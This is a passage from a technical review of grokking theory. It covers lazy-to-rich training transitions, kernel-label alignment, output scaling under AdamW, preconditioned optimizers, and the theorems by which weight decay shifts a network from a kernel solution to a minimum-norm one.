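The teacher task is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues had induced grokking there by doubling the initial weight norm of the network that imitates the teacher. Because this is a regression task, "accuracy" means the share of outputs within some threshold of the teacher's, which Kumar and colleagues set at 0.001. In an appendix, they show that the same run appears to grok at some thresholds but not at others, even though the training and test losses fall together throughout. They conclude that the apparent grokking is an artefact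 of the threshold. So this sweep shows that α affects when the outputs become very precise, but it doesn't show a delay between fitting and generalizing.

The transformer fits the theory less well. It grokked, but it stopped following its linearized version soon after training began. Kumar and colleagues attribute this early departure to weight decay, and they conclude that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning. They also found that a larger α can restore a delay that stronger weight decay had removed.

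Nam and colleagues tested the other controls on MNIST. They trained a tanh network of depth 4 and width 512 on 1,000 images, with squared loss, Adam (η = 0.001) and a weight decay of 0.0001. The network grokked when its initial weights were five times the usual size. They then lowered the weight-to-target ratio in four ways: larger labels, smaller inputs, smaller initial weights and a smaller output scale. Smaller inputs lower the ratio because s is the output required per unit of input. They report that all four changes removed or shortened the delay, as expected from the lower ratio. But the changes are not equivalent in a tanh network, because smaller inputs or initial weights also keep the neurons closer to the range where tanh is almost linear, whereas larger labels don't affect the neurons' initial responses.

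### Output scale under AdamW

*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (February 2026) most directly challenges the transformer sweep. It uses almost the same set-up: a one-layer transformer of width 128 learns addition modulo 113 from 30% of the pairs, over 10,000 full passes through the data with AdamW (η₀ = 0.001, λ = 1). It measures generalization by test loss.

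The objection is that, under AdamW, combining a small α with the rule η = η₀/α² mainly raises the learning rate. Multiplying the output by α also multiplies the gradient by roughly α, but AdamW divides this factor out. The rule also strengthens weight decay when α is small, because standard implementations of AdamW shrink each weight by the fraction ηλ at every step. At α = 0.15, both the learning rate and this fraction would be about 44 times as large as at α = 1. In the same transformer without any output scaling, raising either the learning rate or the weight decay made the network generalize sooner.

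With the rule in place, the study reproduced Kumar and colleagues' finding that a larger α delays generalization. With a fixed learning rate of 0.001, networks with larger α instead generalized sooner. The study attributes this reversal to temperature. Cross-entropy first converts the outputs to probabilities, and a larger α makes these more extreme, which changes the course of training.

This is a serious problem for the transformer sweep, but the reversed trend doesn't show that a larger α makes the network less lazy. When the output starts at zero, the rule keeps the initial speed of the output the same for every α, and the weight updates shrink like 1/α. The study instead describes the rule as keeping the updates the same size. With a fixed learning rate under AdamW, the weights of all the networks move at about the same speed, so a network with a large α fits its training data in fewer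 steps and with less movement. Its weights can then keep moving at that speed, and it may generalize sooner even if its early fit was lazier. Matching the initial speed of the output under AdamW would require a learning rate of roughly η₀/α, with the weight decay adjusted separately, which neither paper tried.

The study also shifted the delay without changing α, the learning rate or the weight decay. It added layer normalization, which rescales a vector of activations to a standard mean and variance, at different points in the transformer. Averaged over five random seeds, the results were:

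| Where the normalization acts | Effect on generalization |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block after attention | Earliest |
| Inputs to both the MLP and attention | Second earliest |
| All inputs to attention | Slightly earlier than without normalization |
| Only the attention inputs that determine how much weight each symbol gets | No generalization within 10,000 passes |

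Normalizing only the values that attention combines also helped a lot, though less than normalizing the MLP's inputs. All the variants in the first three rows learned periodic embeddings like those Nanda and colleagues had found, so normalization affected when the network learned a solution more than what kind it learned.

To explain these shifts, the study proposes that the MLP memorizes examples partly through the size of its input vectors, a shortcut that normalization removes. This explanation does not involve laziness. The test used a transformer without normalization and recomputed the training loss at each step with the MLP's inputs scaled to length 1. This scaling raised the loss sharply while the network was memorizing, but less as it grokked. For the fourth row of the table, the study instead proposes that the embeddings can no longer use their size to adjust how attention spreads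 over the symbols.

The study also tracked the effective rank of the final-layer features on the training examples, which measures how many directions those features occupy. The rank changed continuously during training, and the study concludes that the transformer learns features throughout. This change in rank is evidence that the kernel changed too, because the inner products of these features make up the readout layer's part of the NTK. It also fits the early departure from linearization that Kumar and colleagues saw. The study limits its conclusions to transformers that learn modular addition with adaptive optimizers, so they do not apply to the sweeps with plain gradient descent.

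## Does the match between initial kernel and labels predict the delay?

Kumar and colleagues treat poor alignment between the initial NTK and the labels as a condition of grokking, along with laziness. They treat alignment as a second way to control the delay, and an experimenter can vary alignment without changing the output scale α.

### Alignment and difficulty

Two numbers describe how well a kernel matrix K suits a label vector y. Kernel-label alignment is yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), where ‖K‖ is the Frobenius norm, and difficulty is yᵀK⁻¹y. For labels of length 1, yᵀKy is an average of the kernel's eigenvalues, weighted by how much of y lies along each eigenvector. Difficulty is the same average taken over the inverse eigenvalues. For a kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, they come out as follows:

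| Labels | Alignment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01 | about 0.01 | 100 |
| Halfway between the two | about 0.5 | 50.5 |

The labels in the last row have half the alignment of those in the top row but are fifty times as difficult. Alignment mostly reflects the part of the labels that the kernel can fit easily, while difficulty mostly reflects the rest.

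The polynomial model of Kumar and colleagues is an extreme case. With the eigenvalues given earlier for D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the target has an alignment of about 0.009 and a difficulty of about 10,000. Some 96% of that small alignment comes from the nearly constant part of the target, while the part that depends on the direction β accounts for 99% of the difficulty. (Kumar and colleagues call their measure centered kernel alignment, but the formula they print does not subtract any means. Centring would remove most of the constant part's contribution.)

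Scaling the network's output by α multiplies the kernel by α², which leaves alignment unchanged but divides difficulty by α². Alignment therefore measures only the match between kernel and labels, while difficulty also depends on how lazy the network is.

### Three ways to change the match

Kumar and colleagues first varied ε, which sets the curvature of each neuron's response in the polynomial model. Halving ε cuts the alignment to about a quarter and makes the task four times as difficult. The test loss fell long after the training loss at small ε, but almost immediately at large ε. When they varied α and ε together, the longest delays occurred in networks that were both lazy and badly aligned.

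However, lowering ε slows feature learning as well as changing the initial kernel, because the early growth rate that Bordelon and colleagues derived for the weights along the correct direction, β, is proportional to ε. This slows generalization even in a regime where training and test loss fall together. The ε sweep therefore can't separate the effect of a worse initial match from that of slower feature learning.

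Their next experiment keeps the network fixed and changes the labels. They took Gaussian inputs, computed the initial NTK matrix, and used its j-th eigenvector as the label vector, counting from the largest eigenvalue. All of y then lies along a single eigenvector, so a larger j means lower alignment and higher difficulty by construction. The results were:

- For j = 1, training and test loss fell together.
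- For j = 70, the network grokked.
- For j = 100, the network never generalized.

This experiment is cleaner than the ε sweep, and one can repeat it on any set of inputs. However, an eigenvector only gives values for the inputs in its own matrix, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain how they label the test inputs. The experiment also shows that alignment alone cannot set the delay. When they repeated it with more data in an appendix, keeping j fixed, the network went from failing to generalize, to grokking, to generalizing without delay. Misalignment therefore predicts grokking only relative to a training-set size.

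For a third test, they returned to the polynomial task and added a component of the known solution to the random initial weights, which raises the initial alignment. Even a small addition removed the early rise in test loss that normally accompanies grokking in this model. They interpret this as evidence that alignment controls how high the test loss gets while the network fits its training data, which is a separate question from when the loss falls. The intervention also gives the network a head start on the features it has to learn, which would make it generalize earlier however good the early kernel fit was.

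### Why a worse start can end in a lower test loss

In the ε sweep, the networks with the worst initial alignment ended with the lowest test loss. The explanation depends on how far the weights have to move.

Near the lazy limit, difficulty is approximately the square of the distance the weights move, as in the earlier estimate for the polynomial model. In the one-weight model α(w² − σ²)/2 with target s, the initial kernel is α²σ², so the difficulty is s²/(α²σ²). Dividing its square root by the initial weight σ gives s/(ασ²), which is approximately the relative change in the weight. This is exactly half the relative growth of the kernel found in the previous section, so the kernel changes less when the task is easier.

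A well-aligned network can therefore fit its training data using little more than its initial features. Once the residuals are gone, plain gradient descent stops, and the network keeps whatever test error those features leave. A badly aligned network still has residuals in the weak directions of its kernel. These residuals keep moving the weights until the features change, and the new features may suit the task better than moderately good initial ones.

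The match between the initial kernel and the labels predicts the delay only if the training set contains enough information for the network to find better features. With labels from the 100th eigenvector, the match was the worst of all and the network never generalized.

Two of the conditions for grokking can also conflict. The network must start lazy, but a task whose labels match the initial kernel poorly pushes it out of the lazy regime. A larger α can compensate, since a tenfold increase in α offsets a hundredfold increase in task difficulty. The delay then depends on the balance between α and the mismatch, and it is hard to say how much of the delay is due to alignment.

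### Why modular addition suits the initial kernel badly

Many different networks memorize modular addition before they generalize. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether this happens because the networks' initial kernels happen to share a weakness or because the task is hard for kernels in general. They studied two-layer networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs. In their regression version of the task, the input is one of p³ possible triples of one-hot numbers (a, b, c), and the target is p if a + b leaves remainder c when divided by p, and 0 otherwise.

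An appendix derives the NTK of this network, averaged over its random initial weights. If all the weights are Gaussian with variance 1, the kernel between (a, b, c) and (a′, b′, c′) is, up to a factor for the width,

4·[c = c′] + 6·[a = a′, c = c′] + 6·[b = b′, c = c′] + 4·[all three equal]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The kernel only registers which entries two triples share. Its value between (3, 4, 7) and (3, 5, 8) is zero, and so is its value between (3, 4, 7) and (3, 5, 9). Training on 3 + 4 = 7 therefore gives the lazy network no reason to prefer 3 + 5 = 8 to 3 + 5 = 9.

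The formula also gives the exact eigenvalue of the target. After its average value of 1 is subtracted, the target sums to zero over any one of the three numbers, because for any values of the other two, exactly one choice makes the sum correct. The first three terms of the kernel involve such sums, so they contribute nothing. The last term gives an eigenvalue of 4, the smallest the kernel has. For p = 113, the eigenvalue of a constant function is 52,436, so a lazy network trained on every triple would fit the average about 13,000 times faster than anything that distinguishes correct sums from incorrect ones.

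Mohamadi and colleagues' main argument is more general and does not depend on this formula. Suppose we scramble the names of the numbers, separately for a, b and c, throughout the training and test data. With one-hot inputs, this only changes which weights belong to which number. The initial weights are independent draws from the same distribution, so on average the network learns the scrambled table exactly as well as the original. The same holds under Adam and, with small changes to the argument, for a one-layer transformer.

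A network that learns features can still learn addition despite this symmetry, because it can adapt its features to whichever table it receives. A kernel method uses a kernel that is fixed before the data is known. With n training examples, its predictions are combinations of n fixed functions, and these would have to work for all the scrambled tables. But the scrambled tables spread evenly over almost p³ directions, so n functions can capture only about n/p³ of those directions.

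The resulting theorem shows that a permutation-symmetric kernel method needs a constant fraction of all possible data to do appreciably better than a predictor that always outputs zero. By the explicit bound in the appendix, with 30% of the data at p = 113, the expected squared loss is still at least 69% of the zero predictor's, and the kernel needs almost half the data before its loss can fall below 50%. Mohamadi and colleagues also prove that a width of order n/p, up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the initial NTK to reach zero training loss. So in the regression task a lazy network can memorize the training data, but it provably cannot generalize well in squared loss unless it is trained on much of the table.

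Networks outside the kernel regime can generalize from fewer training examples. If a network fits the training data and none of its weights is much larger than necessary, slightly more than order p² of the p³ triples are enough for a low squared loss. Mohamadi and colleagues construct such a network by hand from sines and cosines, with 8p hidden neurons and no weight larger than 1.

They also analyze the usual classification task, in which the network sees a and b and picks c from p classes. About p^(5/3) of the p² possible pairs suffice for a low error rate, as long as the weights stay bounded and the margin on the training data is large enough. At p = 113, that is about 2,600 pairs, or 21% of the total, although this estimate ignores the bound's constants and logarithmic factors.

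In experiments with p between 113 and 613, the training-set size needed for good test accuracy grew roughly as the p^(5/3) bound suggests. To check whether gradient descent finds networks with small weights, Mohamadi and colleagues also added a tiny penalty on the largest weight, and that weight did not grow with p. Reducing the initialization scale σ removed the gap between training and test accuracy but slowed training. The NTK changed far more after the networks had fitted their training data than before. They saw the same pattern in a one-layer transformer trained with AdamW, but they don't claim their kernel theorem covers it, because training with AdamW is not known to behave like a kernel method at first.

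The theory leaves two gaps. The lower bound for kernels applies to squared loss, but a classifier can have a large squared loss and still classify every input correctly. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy, which is how most experiments on modular addition measure grokking. They also say they don't know when the network will leave the kernel regime. Their theorems explain why the early solution is poor and why a later one can be good, but don't predict how long the delay lasts.

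### Does alignment predict how long the delay lasts?

Modular addition is a counterexample to any simple link between initial alignment and delay. The addition table is a Latin square, meaning that every number appears exactly once in each row and column, and the eigenvalue calculation above used no other property of addition. Over the complete table, every Latin square therefore has the same initial alignment and the same difficulty, including one filled in at random. A random square has no rule to discover, so no amount of training will let a network fill in its missing entries, apart from a few that it could find by elimination. The kernel solution is equally poor for both tables. Feature learning can lead to generalization only on the addition table, even though the initial alignment is the same for both.

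In the polynomial model, raising the output scale α lengthens the delay without changing the alignment between the initial kernel and the labels. So alignment at initialization predicts how badly the early solution will generalize, but how long that solution lasts also depends on the speed of feature learning, the amount of data, and whether better features exist.

Alignment could still predict the delay across tasks that are similar in these other respects. No study appears to have tested this by measuring initial alignment on many tasks and regressing the delay on it. The closest experiment is an intervention in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, on a task with 97 possible labels. For the first 3,000 updates, a penalty pushed the network's NTK, averaged over pairs of labels, towards a pattern suited to the task. Training then continued without the penalty. Across 40 pairs of runs, each pair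 sharing the same data and initial weights, the runs with the penalty generalized earlier.

The paired runs are otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that better early alignment can shorten the delay on a fixed task. But it does not isolate alignment as a measure of the match, because pushing the kernel towards the task also gives the network some of the features it would otherwise have had to learn. According to the study, the penalty changed several components of the kernel at once, and the experiment tested only the direction of the effect.

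Two other papers try to predict the delay from different quantities, and neither tests the initial match between kernel and labels. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted a contraction rate to each of 20 runs of a transformer and found a correlation of −0.81 with the delay, so faster contraction went with earlier generalization. The comparison is across random seeds, not tasks, and it excludes 10 other runs that fit poorly or did not grok in time. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts the delay from the logarithm of a ratio of weight norms.

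### Removing spectral bias with a different optimizer

Another way to test the role of the kernel is to keep the task and change how fast training fits the kernel's weak directions. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, did this with optimizers that rescale the gradient. Their main choice was the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which updates the weights by

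w ← w − η(ρI + JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr

Here r is the vector of residuals, J contains the gradient of the output for each training example, and ρ is a small damping constant. (I is the identity matrix.)

Under Levenberg–Marquardt, the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks at rate μ/(μ + ρ) instead of μ. For the kernel with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, setting ρ = 0.01 changes the rates to 0.99 and 0.5, so they differ by a factor of about two instead of 100. As ρ approaches zero, the method becomes Gauss–Newton, under which all directions converge at the same rate except those whose eigenvalues are too small to invert reliably.

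Jiang and colleagues expected this to shorten the lazy phase and with it the delay. They tried four tasks:

| Task | Ordinary training | Preconditioned training |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 23, two-layer network (accuracy) | Delay grows with the output scale | Much shorter delay, with similar test curves at every output scale |
| Quadratic regression, D = 100, 450 examples (loss) | Delay grows with α | Much shorter delay that no longer depends on α |
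| MNIST, 1,000 images, enlarged initial weights (accuracy) | Long delay with AdamW | Shorter delay, but lower final test accuracy |
| Addition modulo 97, two-layer transformer (accuracy) | About 100% validation accuracy with Adam | Validation accuracy rises earlier but stalls near 45% |

The regression result is the most informative because it uses the model in which the theory is clearest and measures the delay in the loss. However, the choice of damping constant weakens it. The constant was 0.1/α, so networks with a larger α also received a stronger correction, which may partly explain why the delay stopped depending on α.

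On MNIST, Jiang and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by switching to AdamW after 2,000 Levenberg–Marquardt iterations, which brought test accuracy to at least the level that first-order training reaches. After 3,000 preconditioned steps, the transformer still needed about as many Adam iterations to generalize fully as a network trained with Adam from the start, and its validation loss rose sharply on the way. On the other tasks, preconditioning reduced the number of iterations, but each one takes more computation than an ordinary gradient step.

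Jiang and colleagues call their results "strong evidence" that grokking is a transition between the lazy and rich regimes. The results do show that slow progress in the weak directions contributes to the delay, as the theory predicts. But preconditioning does not improve the lazy solution itself. In a linearized network with squared loss, the preconditioned updates are still combinations of the training examples' gradients, so training until the residuals vanish gives the same kernel regression solution as gradient descent, only sooner. If that solution generalizes badly, any network that generalizes well must have changed its features.

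The experiments don't show how that happened. The network may have finished its lazy fit early and then learned features, as Jiang and colleagues propose. But preconditioning also moves the weights the long distance that a difficult task requires in far fewer steps, which could change the features during the fit and skip the lazy phase. Measuring the NTK throughout the runs would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper reports only losses, accuracies, weight norms and errors by frequency.

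To explain the lower final accuracy, Jiang and colleagues suggest that preconditioned networks tend to remain near the lazy regime. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that these networks generalize earlier because they leave that regime sooner. Both could be true if the networks learn some useful features early and then stop, but Jiang and colleagues don't test this. The results also fit another explanation they draw on, in which networks learn low frequencies first and the test data depend on higher ones. That explanation requires spectral bias but no switch from fixed to changing features.

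However, preconditioning made little difference to when test accuracy jumped in one of their control experiments, which used cross-entropy and only 200 MNIST images. Accuracy stayed near 55% and later rose to about 75%. The training loss had already reached zero to machine precision, so no residuals remained for the optimizer to rescale, and only weight decay was still moving the weights.

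## Why do early and late training prefer different solutions?

Weight decay can keep changing a network after it has fitted its training data, as in the experiment with 200 MNIST images. Lyu and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of networks, weight decay slowly moves the network from one solution that fits the data to another, and the two can generalize very differently.

According to Lyu and colleagues, the implicit bias of training changes over time. A network with large initial weights first behaves like a kernel method and finds the fit that requires the smallest change to those weights. Much later, it reaches a fit that needs only small weights overall. The network groks if the first fit generalizes badly and the second generalizes well.

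### The assumptions

The weights start at σθ, where θ is a fixed vector and σ is a large number. The theorems describe the limit in which σ goes to infinity while the weight decay λ shrinks like some power of 1/σ. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so a time t corresponds to about t/η steps of gradient descent with learning rate η.

Lyu and colleagues make three assumptions about the network and its data:

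- The network is homogeneous of degree L, and its output is twice continuously differentiable in the weights. This excludes ReLU networks, which are homogeneous but have kinks.
- The initial output is zero for every input. Setting the last layer's initial weights to zero achieves this.
- In classification, some linear function of the initial gradients ∇f(θ, x) separates the two classes in the training set. In regression, the gradients for the training examples are linearly independent, so the kernel matrix is invertible.

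The third assumption is mild when the network has many more weights than training examples. The classification theorems cover two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and use the exponential loss e^(−yf), which is close to cross-entropy for examples the network already classifies confidently. The regression theorems use squared loss.

### The theorems

The network changes from one solution to the other around the time (1/λ) log σ, where log is the natural logarithm:

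| Time | Classification | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Just before (1/λ) log σ | The maximum-margin classifier for the initial NTK | Kernel regression with the initial NTK |
| Slightly later | A first-order candidate for the network's own maximum-margin solution | A first-order candidate for the smallest weights that fit the data |

Here "just before" means at the time (1 − c)(1/λ) log σ, for any fixed c between 0 and 1. "Slightly later" means at some time between (1/λ) log σ and (1 + c)(1/λ) log σ.

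Written as optimization problems, the early and late solutions look almost the same. In classification they are

early: the smallest ‖h‖ such that yᵢ ∇f(θ, xᵢ) · h ≥ 1 for every training example

late: the smallest ‖w‖ such that yᵢ f(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

For a homogeneous network, finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 is the same as maximizing the margin. In regression, the constraints become ∇f(θ, xᵢ) · h = yᵢ and f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ.

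Both problems minimize the length of a vector, but h is a change to the linearized network, while w contains all the weights of the real one. A function can require a short h but a long w, or the reverse, so early and late training can favor different functions.

The late theorem is weaker than the early one, which identifies the predictor at a definite time. For large σ, the late theorem guarantees only that the weights come close to a candidate solution at some moment in the window, not that they stay there.

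The formula also predicts that halving λ roughly doubles the delay, while multiplying σ by ten adds 2.3/λ to it. A larger σ also makes the network fit its training data sooner, because the initial kernel grows like σ^(2(L−1)). This further widens the gap between fitting and generalizing.

### How weight decay ends the lazy phase

Scaling up the initial weights θ of an L-homogeneous network by σ has the same effect on laziness as multiplying its output by σ^L. Lyu and colleagues show that weight decay of strength λ gradually undoes this scaling. For most of the delay, the weights are approximately σe^(−λt)θ, so their norm shrinks while their direction stays almost the same, and the effective output scale falls as (σe^(−λt))^L.

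While this number is large, a tiny change in direction can fit the training data, and the linearization remains accurate. By t = (1/λ) log σ, the number has fallen to 1. The network must then change direction substantially to keep fitting the data, and this changes its features.

This differs slightly from standard lazy training, in which the weights barely move. Here the weights can shrink by a large factor before any features change. All the gradients shrink together, so the kernel shrinks without changing shape.

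One can follow the whole process in a network with two weights and no input, f = u² − v². Both weights start at σ, so the output starts at zero. The loss pushes log u and log v by equal amounts in opposite directions, which leaves the product uv unaffected. Only weight decay changes it, so

uv = σ²e^(−2λt)

exactly. If the target is 1 and σ = 10, the weights develop as follows, ignoring the small residual that weight decay causes:

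| λt | uv | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0, just after fitting | 100 | 10.03 | 9.98 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 4.6 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The output is 1 in every row. In the first row, the weights still point almost exactly in their initial direction. In the last row, they have reached u = 1 and v = 0, the smallest weights that produce the target.

Lyu and colleagues emphasize that the transition is provably sharp, since c can be arbitrarily small, but this result concerns very large σ. In the two-weight network, uv takes 2.3/λ to fall from 10 to 0.1, whatever σ is. At σ = 10, the predicted delay is also 2.3/λ, so the transition takes as long as the wait before it. The transition would take a tenth of the delay only if σ were about 10¹⁰. Plots of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes a change late in training look more abrupt. Test accuracy can also jump faster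 than the weights change.

### From L2 to L1 margin

The two-weight network becomes a linear classifier if each input coordinate has its own pair of weights:

f(x) = Σ (uₖ² − vₖ²) xₖ

This is called a diagonal linear network. It can only compute linear functions of x, with effective weights bₖ = uₖ² − vₖ². If all the weights start at σ, the initial kernel is proportional to x · x′. The early solution is therefore the ordinary maximum-margin linear classifier, which minimizes the L2 norm of b, the square root of Σ bₖ².

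The late solution minimizes Σ (uₖ² + vₖ²) instead. For a given bₖ, uₖ² + vₖ² is smallest when either uₖ or vₖ is zero, and its minimum is |bₖ|. The minimum total is the L1 norm, Σ |bₖ|. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) both have L2 norm 1, but their L1 norms are 1 and 2. Late training therefore favours classifiers that depend on few coordinates.

For this network, the equations of gradient flow have a solution that connects the two preferences:

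bₖ = 2σ²e^(−2λt) sinh(Σ aᵢ xᵢₖ)

where the sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and the coefficients aᵢ change during training. The function sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2 is nearly equal to z when z is small and grows exponentially when z is large. Early on, the factor in front is large, so the sums inside can stay small, and b is approximately a combination of the training inputs, as in a kernel method. As the factor shrinks, the sums have to grow to keep the data fitted, and sinh then exaggerates the differences between coordinates. Sums of 0.5 and 0.3 give effective weights in the ratio 1.7 to 1, but sums of 5 and 3 give a ratio of 7.4 to 1.

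Lyu and colleagues tested this on 256 inputs, each with 100,000 coordinates equal to 1 or −1. Only three coordinates affected the label, which was the sign of their sum after random sign flips. With λ = 0.001, the network fitted the training set quickly but failed on test inputs. Much later, its test accuracy rose to 100%.

A rough calculation explains the early failure. With this many coordinates, the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, so the L2 solution is close to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. Each relevant coordinate is about 128 in that sum, because it agrees with the label in three quarters of cases, while an irrelevant coordinate typically has a size of 16. For a new input, the three relevant coordinates together contribute about 192 in the right direction on average, but the other 99,997 add random noise of about 5,000, so test accuracy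 is only slightly above 50%. Each relevant coordinate is still larger than the largest irrelevant one, which is probably about 70, so sinh can amplify the right coordinates later.

The paper's generalization bounds are less informative about this experiment. They show that, with k relevant coordinates out of d, order k² log d examples are enough for the L1 solution and order kd for the L2 solution. These are upper bounds on the number of examples needed, so they can't show that the L2 solution fails with fewer. For the L1 solution with k = 3, d = 100,000 and 256 examples, the bound on the test error exceeds 1, so it doesn't guarantee that this solution generalizes.

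The experiment also shows that the time formula can't be taken too literally. The initial weights had a norm of 128, or about 0.29 for each of the 200,000 weights. If θ is the vector of ones, as in the paper's analysis, then σ is 0.29 and the predicted time, (1/λ) log σ, is negative. Choosing a different length for θ shifts the predicted time by a constant multiple of 1/λ, which is negligible only when σ is extremely large. The network still starts out lazy because it has so many coordinates that each effective weight needs to change very little.

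### Why a KKT point may not be the best solution

The late theorems refer to Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) points, which satisfy a first-order condition for a constrained minimum. In the maximum-margin problem, the condition is that

w = Σ μᵢ yᵢ ∇f(w, xᵢ)

with coefficients μᵢ that are never negative, and are zero for every example whose score exceeds the minimum of 1. Under mild conditions, the best solution satisfies this condition, but worse ones can satisfy it too.

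Suppose a diagonal network has two coordinates and one training example, x = (1, 2), with label +1. Setting u₁ = 1 and all other weights to zero gives a score of 1 and a squared weight norm of 1. Setting u₂ = 1/√2 and all other weights to zero gives the same score with a squared norm of only ½. Both are KKT points. At the first, the gradient of the output with respect to u₂ is 4u₂ = 0, so the first-order conditions hold even though increasing u₂ would allow a smaller norm.

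Gradient flow from positive weights might well avoid the worse point in this example, but the theorems do not rule out such points in general. Lyu and colleagues say only that they believe one could prove global optimality for diagonal networks.

### Misgrokking

The same theorems predict that long training can also make a network worse. If the kernel solution generalizes and the late solution does not, test accuracy should start high and then drop sharply. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking" and produced it in the same diagonal network.

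In one experiment, the inputs came from a Gaussian distribution, with the two classes pushed apart by 25 along a random direction. With 32 training examples, the network first reached 100% test accuracy, because a classifier with a large L2 margin easily finds such a gap. After much longer training, its accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, because late training tends to produce a classifier that separates the training examples with only a few coordinates, and the gap was spread over many.

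The transition from lazy to rich training therefore explains why the solution changes late, but whether the change helps depends on the data. In the sparse task, the labels depended on three coordinates, so the L1 preference helped.

### Completing a multiplication table

The regression theorems apply to filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Lyu and colleagues used a 97 × 97 multiplication table whose entry in row i and column j is ij/97², and trained on a random 5% of the entries, or about 470. Their model writes the matrix as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are 97 × 97 weight matrices that both start at σ times the identity. The model is smooth and homogeneous of degree 2, so it satisfies the theorems' assumptions.

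In the kernel regime, this model predicts zero for every unseen entry unless the training data includes its mirror image across the diagonal. At the start, the gradient for an entry involves only its own position in U and V and the mirror-image position. The kernel value between entries that aren't mirror images is therefore zero, so fitting one doesn't change the prediction for the other.

The smallest weights that produce a given symmetric matrix have a squared norm equal to the sum of the absolute values of its eigenvalues, called the nuclear norm. Late training therefore has an L1 preference again, but it favors few large eigenvalues instead of few large coordinates. Suppose a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix has first row (1, 1) and second row (1, z), with z unknown. The kernel solution sets z = 0, which gives a nuclear norm of about 2.24. The minimum is 2, at z = 1, where the two rows are equal.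 The rows of a multiplication table are similarly multiples of one another.

The experiment used σ = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001. The training loss reached its minimum after roughly 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The formula gives

(1/(ηλ)) log σ = 100,000 × 2.3 ≈ 230,000 steps

which is about a quarter of the observed number. This is a reasonable order-of-magnitude check, but no more than that. The theory leaves out constant multiples of 1/(ηλ), each worth 100,000 steps here, and a single run cannot test whether the delay grows like log σ.

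For this problem, Lyu and colleagues also prove that gradient flow eventually reaches a global minimum and approximately recovers the matrix. Their proof adds a small random perturbation to the initial weights to keep training from getting stuck, and it requires on the order of d log² d observed entries for a d × d matrix. At d = 97, that is about 2,000 entries even if we ignore constant factors, so the proof does not cover the run with 470. The proof also doesn't bound how long recovery takes, so it doesn't show that recovery happens near (1/λ) log σ.

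So neither example has a complete proof of grokking. For diagonal networks, the late theorem gives a time but guarantees only a KKT point, which may not be the global minimum. A separate theorem for matrix completion guarantees the global minimum without giving a time. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves bounds on the grokking time in ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay), but lists an end-to-end proof of grokking through a lazy-to-rich transition as an open question.

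### Modular addition

The theorems don't cover the modular addition runs of Lyu and colleagues, because those runs use ReLU units, 97 classes and cross-entropy. The network had 1,024 hidden neurons and trained on 40% of the pairs. The time scale of 1/(ηλ) is still about right. It equals 5 million steps here, and test accuracy jumped after about 10 million.

Increasing σ from 1 to 100 delayed the jump, as the theory predicts. In these runs, the second layer's weights started at zero to keep training stable. The formula implies about 23 million extra steps, but the paper reports only that the jump came later and does not compare the delay with the formula.

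Stronger weight decay made the jump come earlier, but above a fairly small threshold it prevented the network from continuing to fit the training data, and training accuracy eventually collapsed.

Two later papers support the predicted dependence on λ and η. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* finds that generalization time scales as 1/(ηλ) in modular addition, even in a transformer that is not exactly homogeneous. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives a time proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ) for linear models trained with momentum β, and finds the same scaling in modular addition. The factor 1 − β appears because momentum makes each step effectively larger. Kim's result comes from directions in which weight decay can change the weights without affecting the training predictions, so the 1/(ηλ) scaling is not specific to a lazy-to-rich transition. Checking for the log σ factor would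 be a more distinctive test of that transition.

### Training without weight decay

A classifier can grok even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier theorems showing that gradient flow on a homogeneous network approaches a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem. With exponential loss or cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing, and their direction keeps drifting towards a larger margin.

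This drift is extremely slow. When the modular addition run was repeated with λ = 0, the network fitted the training set early, but test accuracy rose from about 0% to 100% only as the training time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, far beyond any ordinary training run. The simulation could reach such times because it divided the learning rate by the current loss, which makes the steps enormous once the loss is tiny.

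Weight decay removes the influence of the initial weights by shrinking them exponentially. Without weight decay, the learned part of the weights has to outgrow the initial part, which requires scores of about σ^L. But under exponential loss, the gradient with respect to an example's score q is proportional to e^(−q), so scores grow only like log t. The transition therefore takes time of roughly e^(σ^L), which is about 10⁴³ for σ = 10 and L = 2.

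*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) finds a similar slowdown in a much simpler setting, a linear classifier with a trainable bias. The weight norm also grows only logarithmically there, so the time to generalize grows exponentially with a measure of imbalance between the classes' closest examples. However, the paper notes that it does not observe grokking in its usual form.

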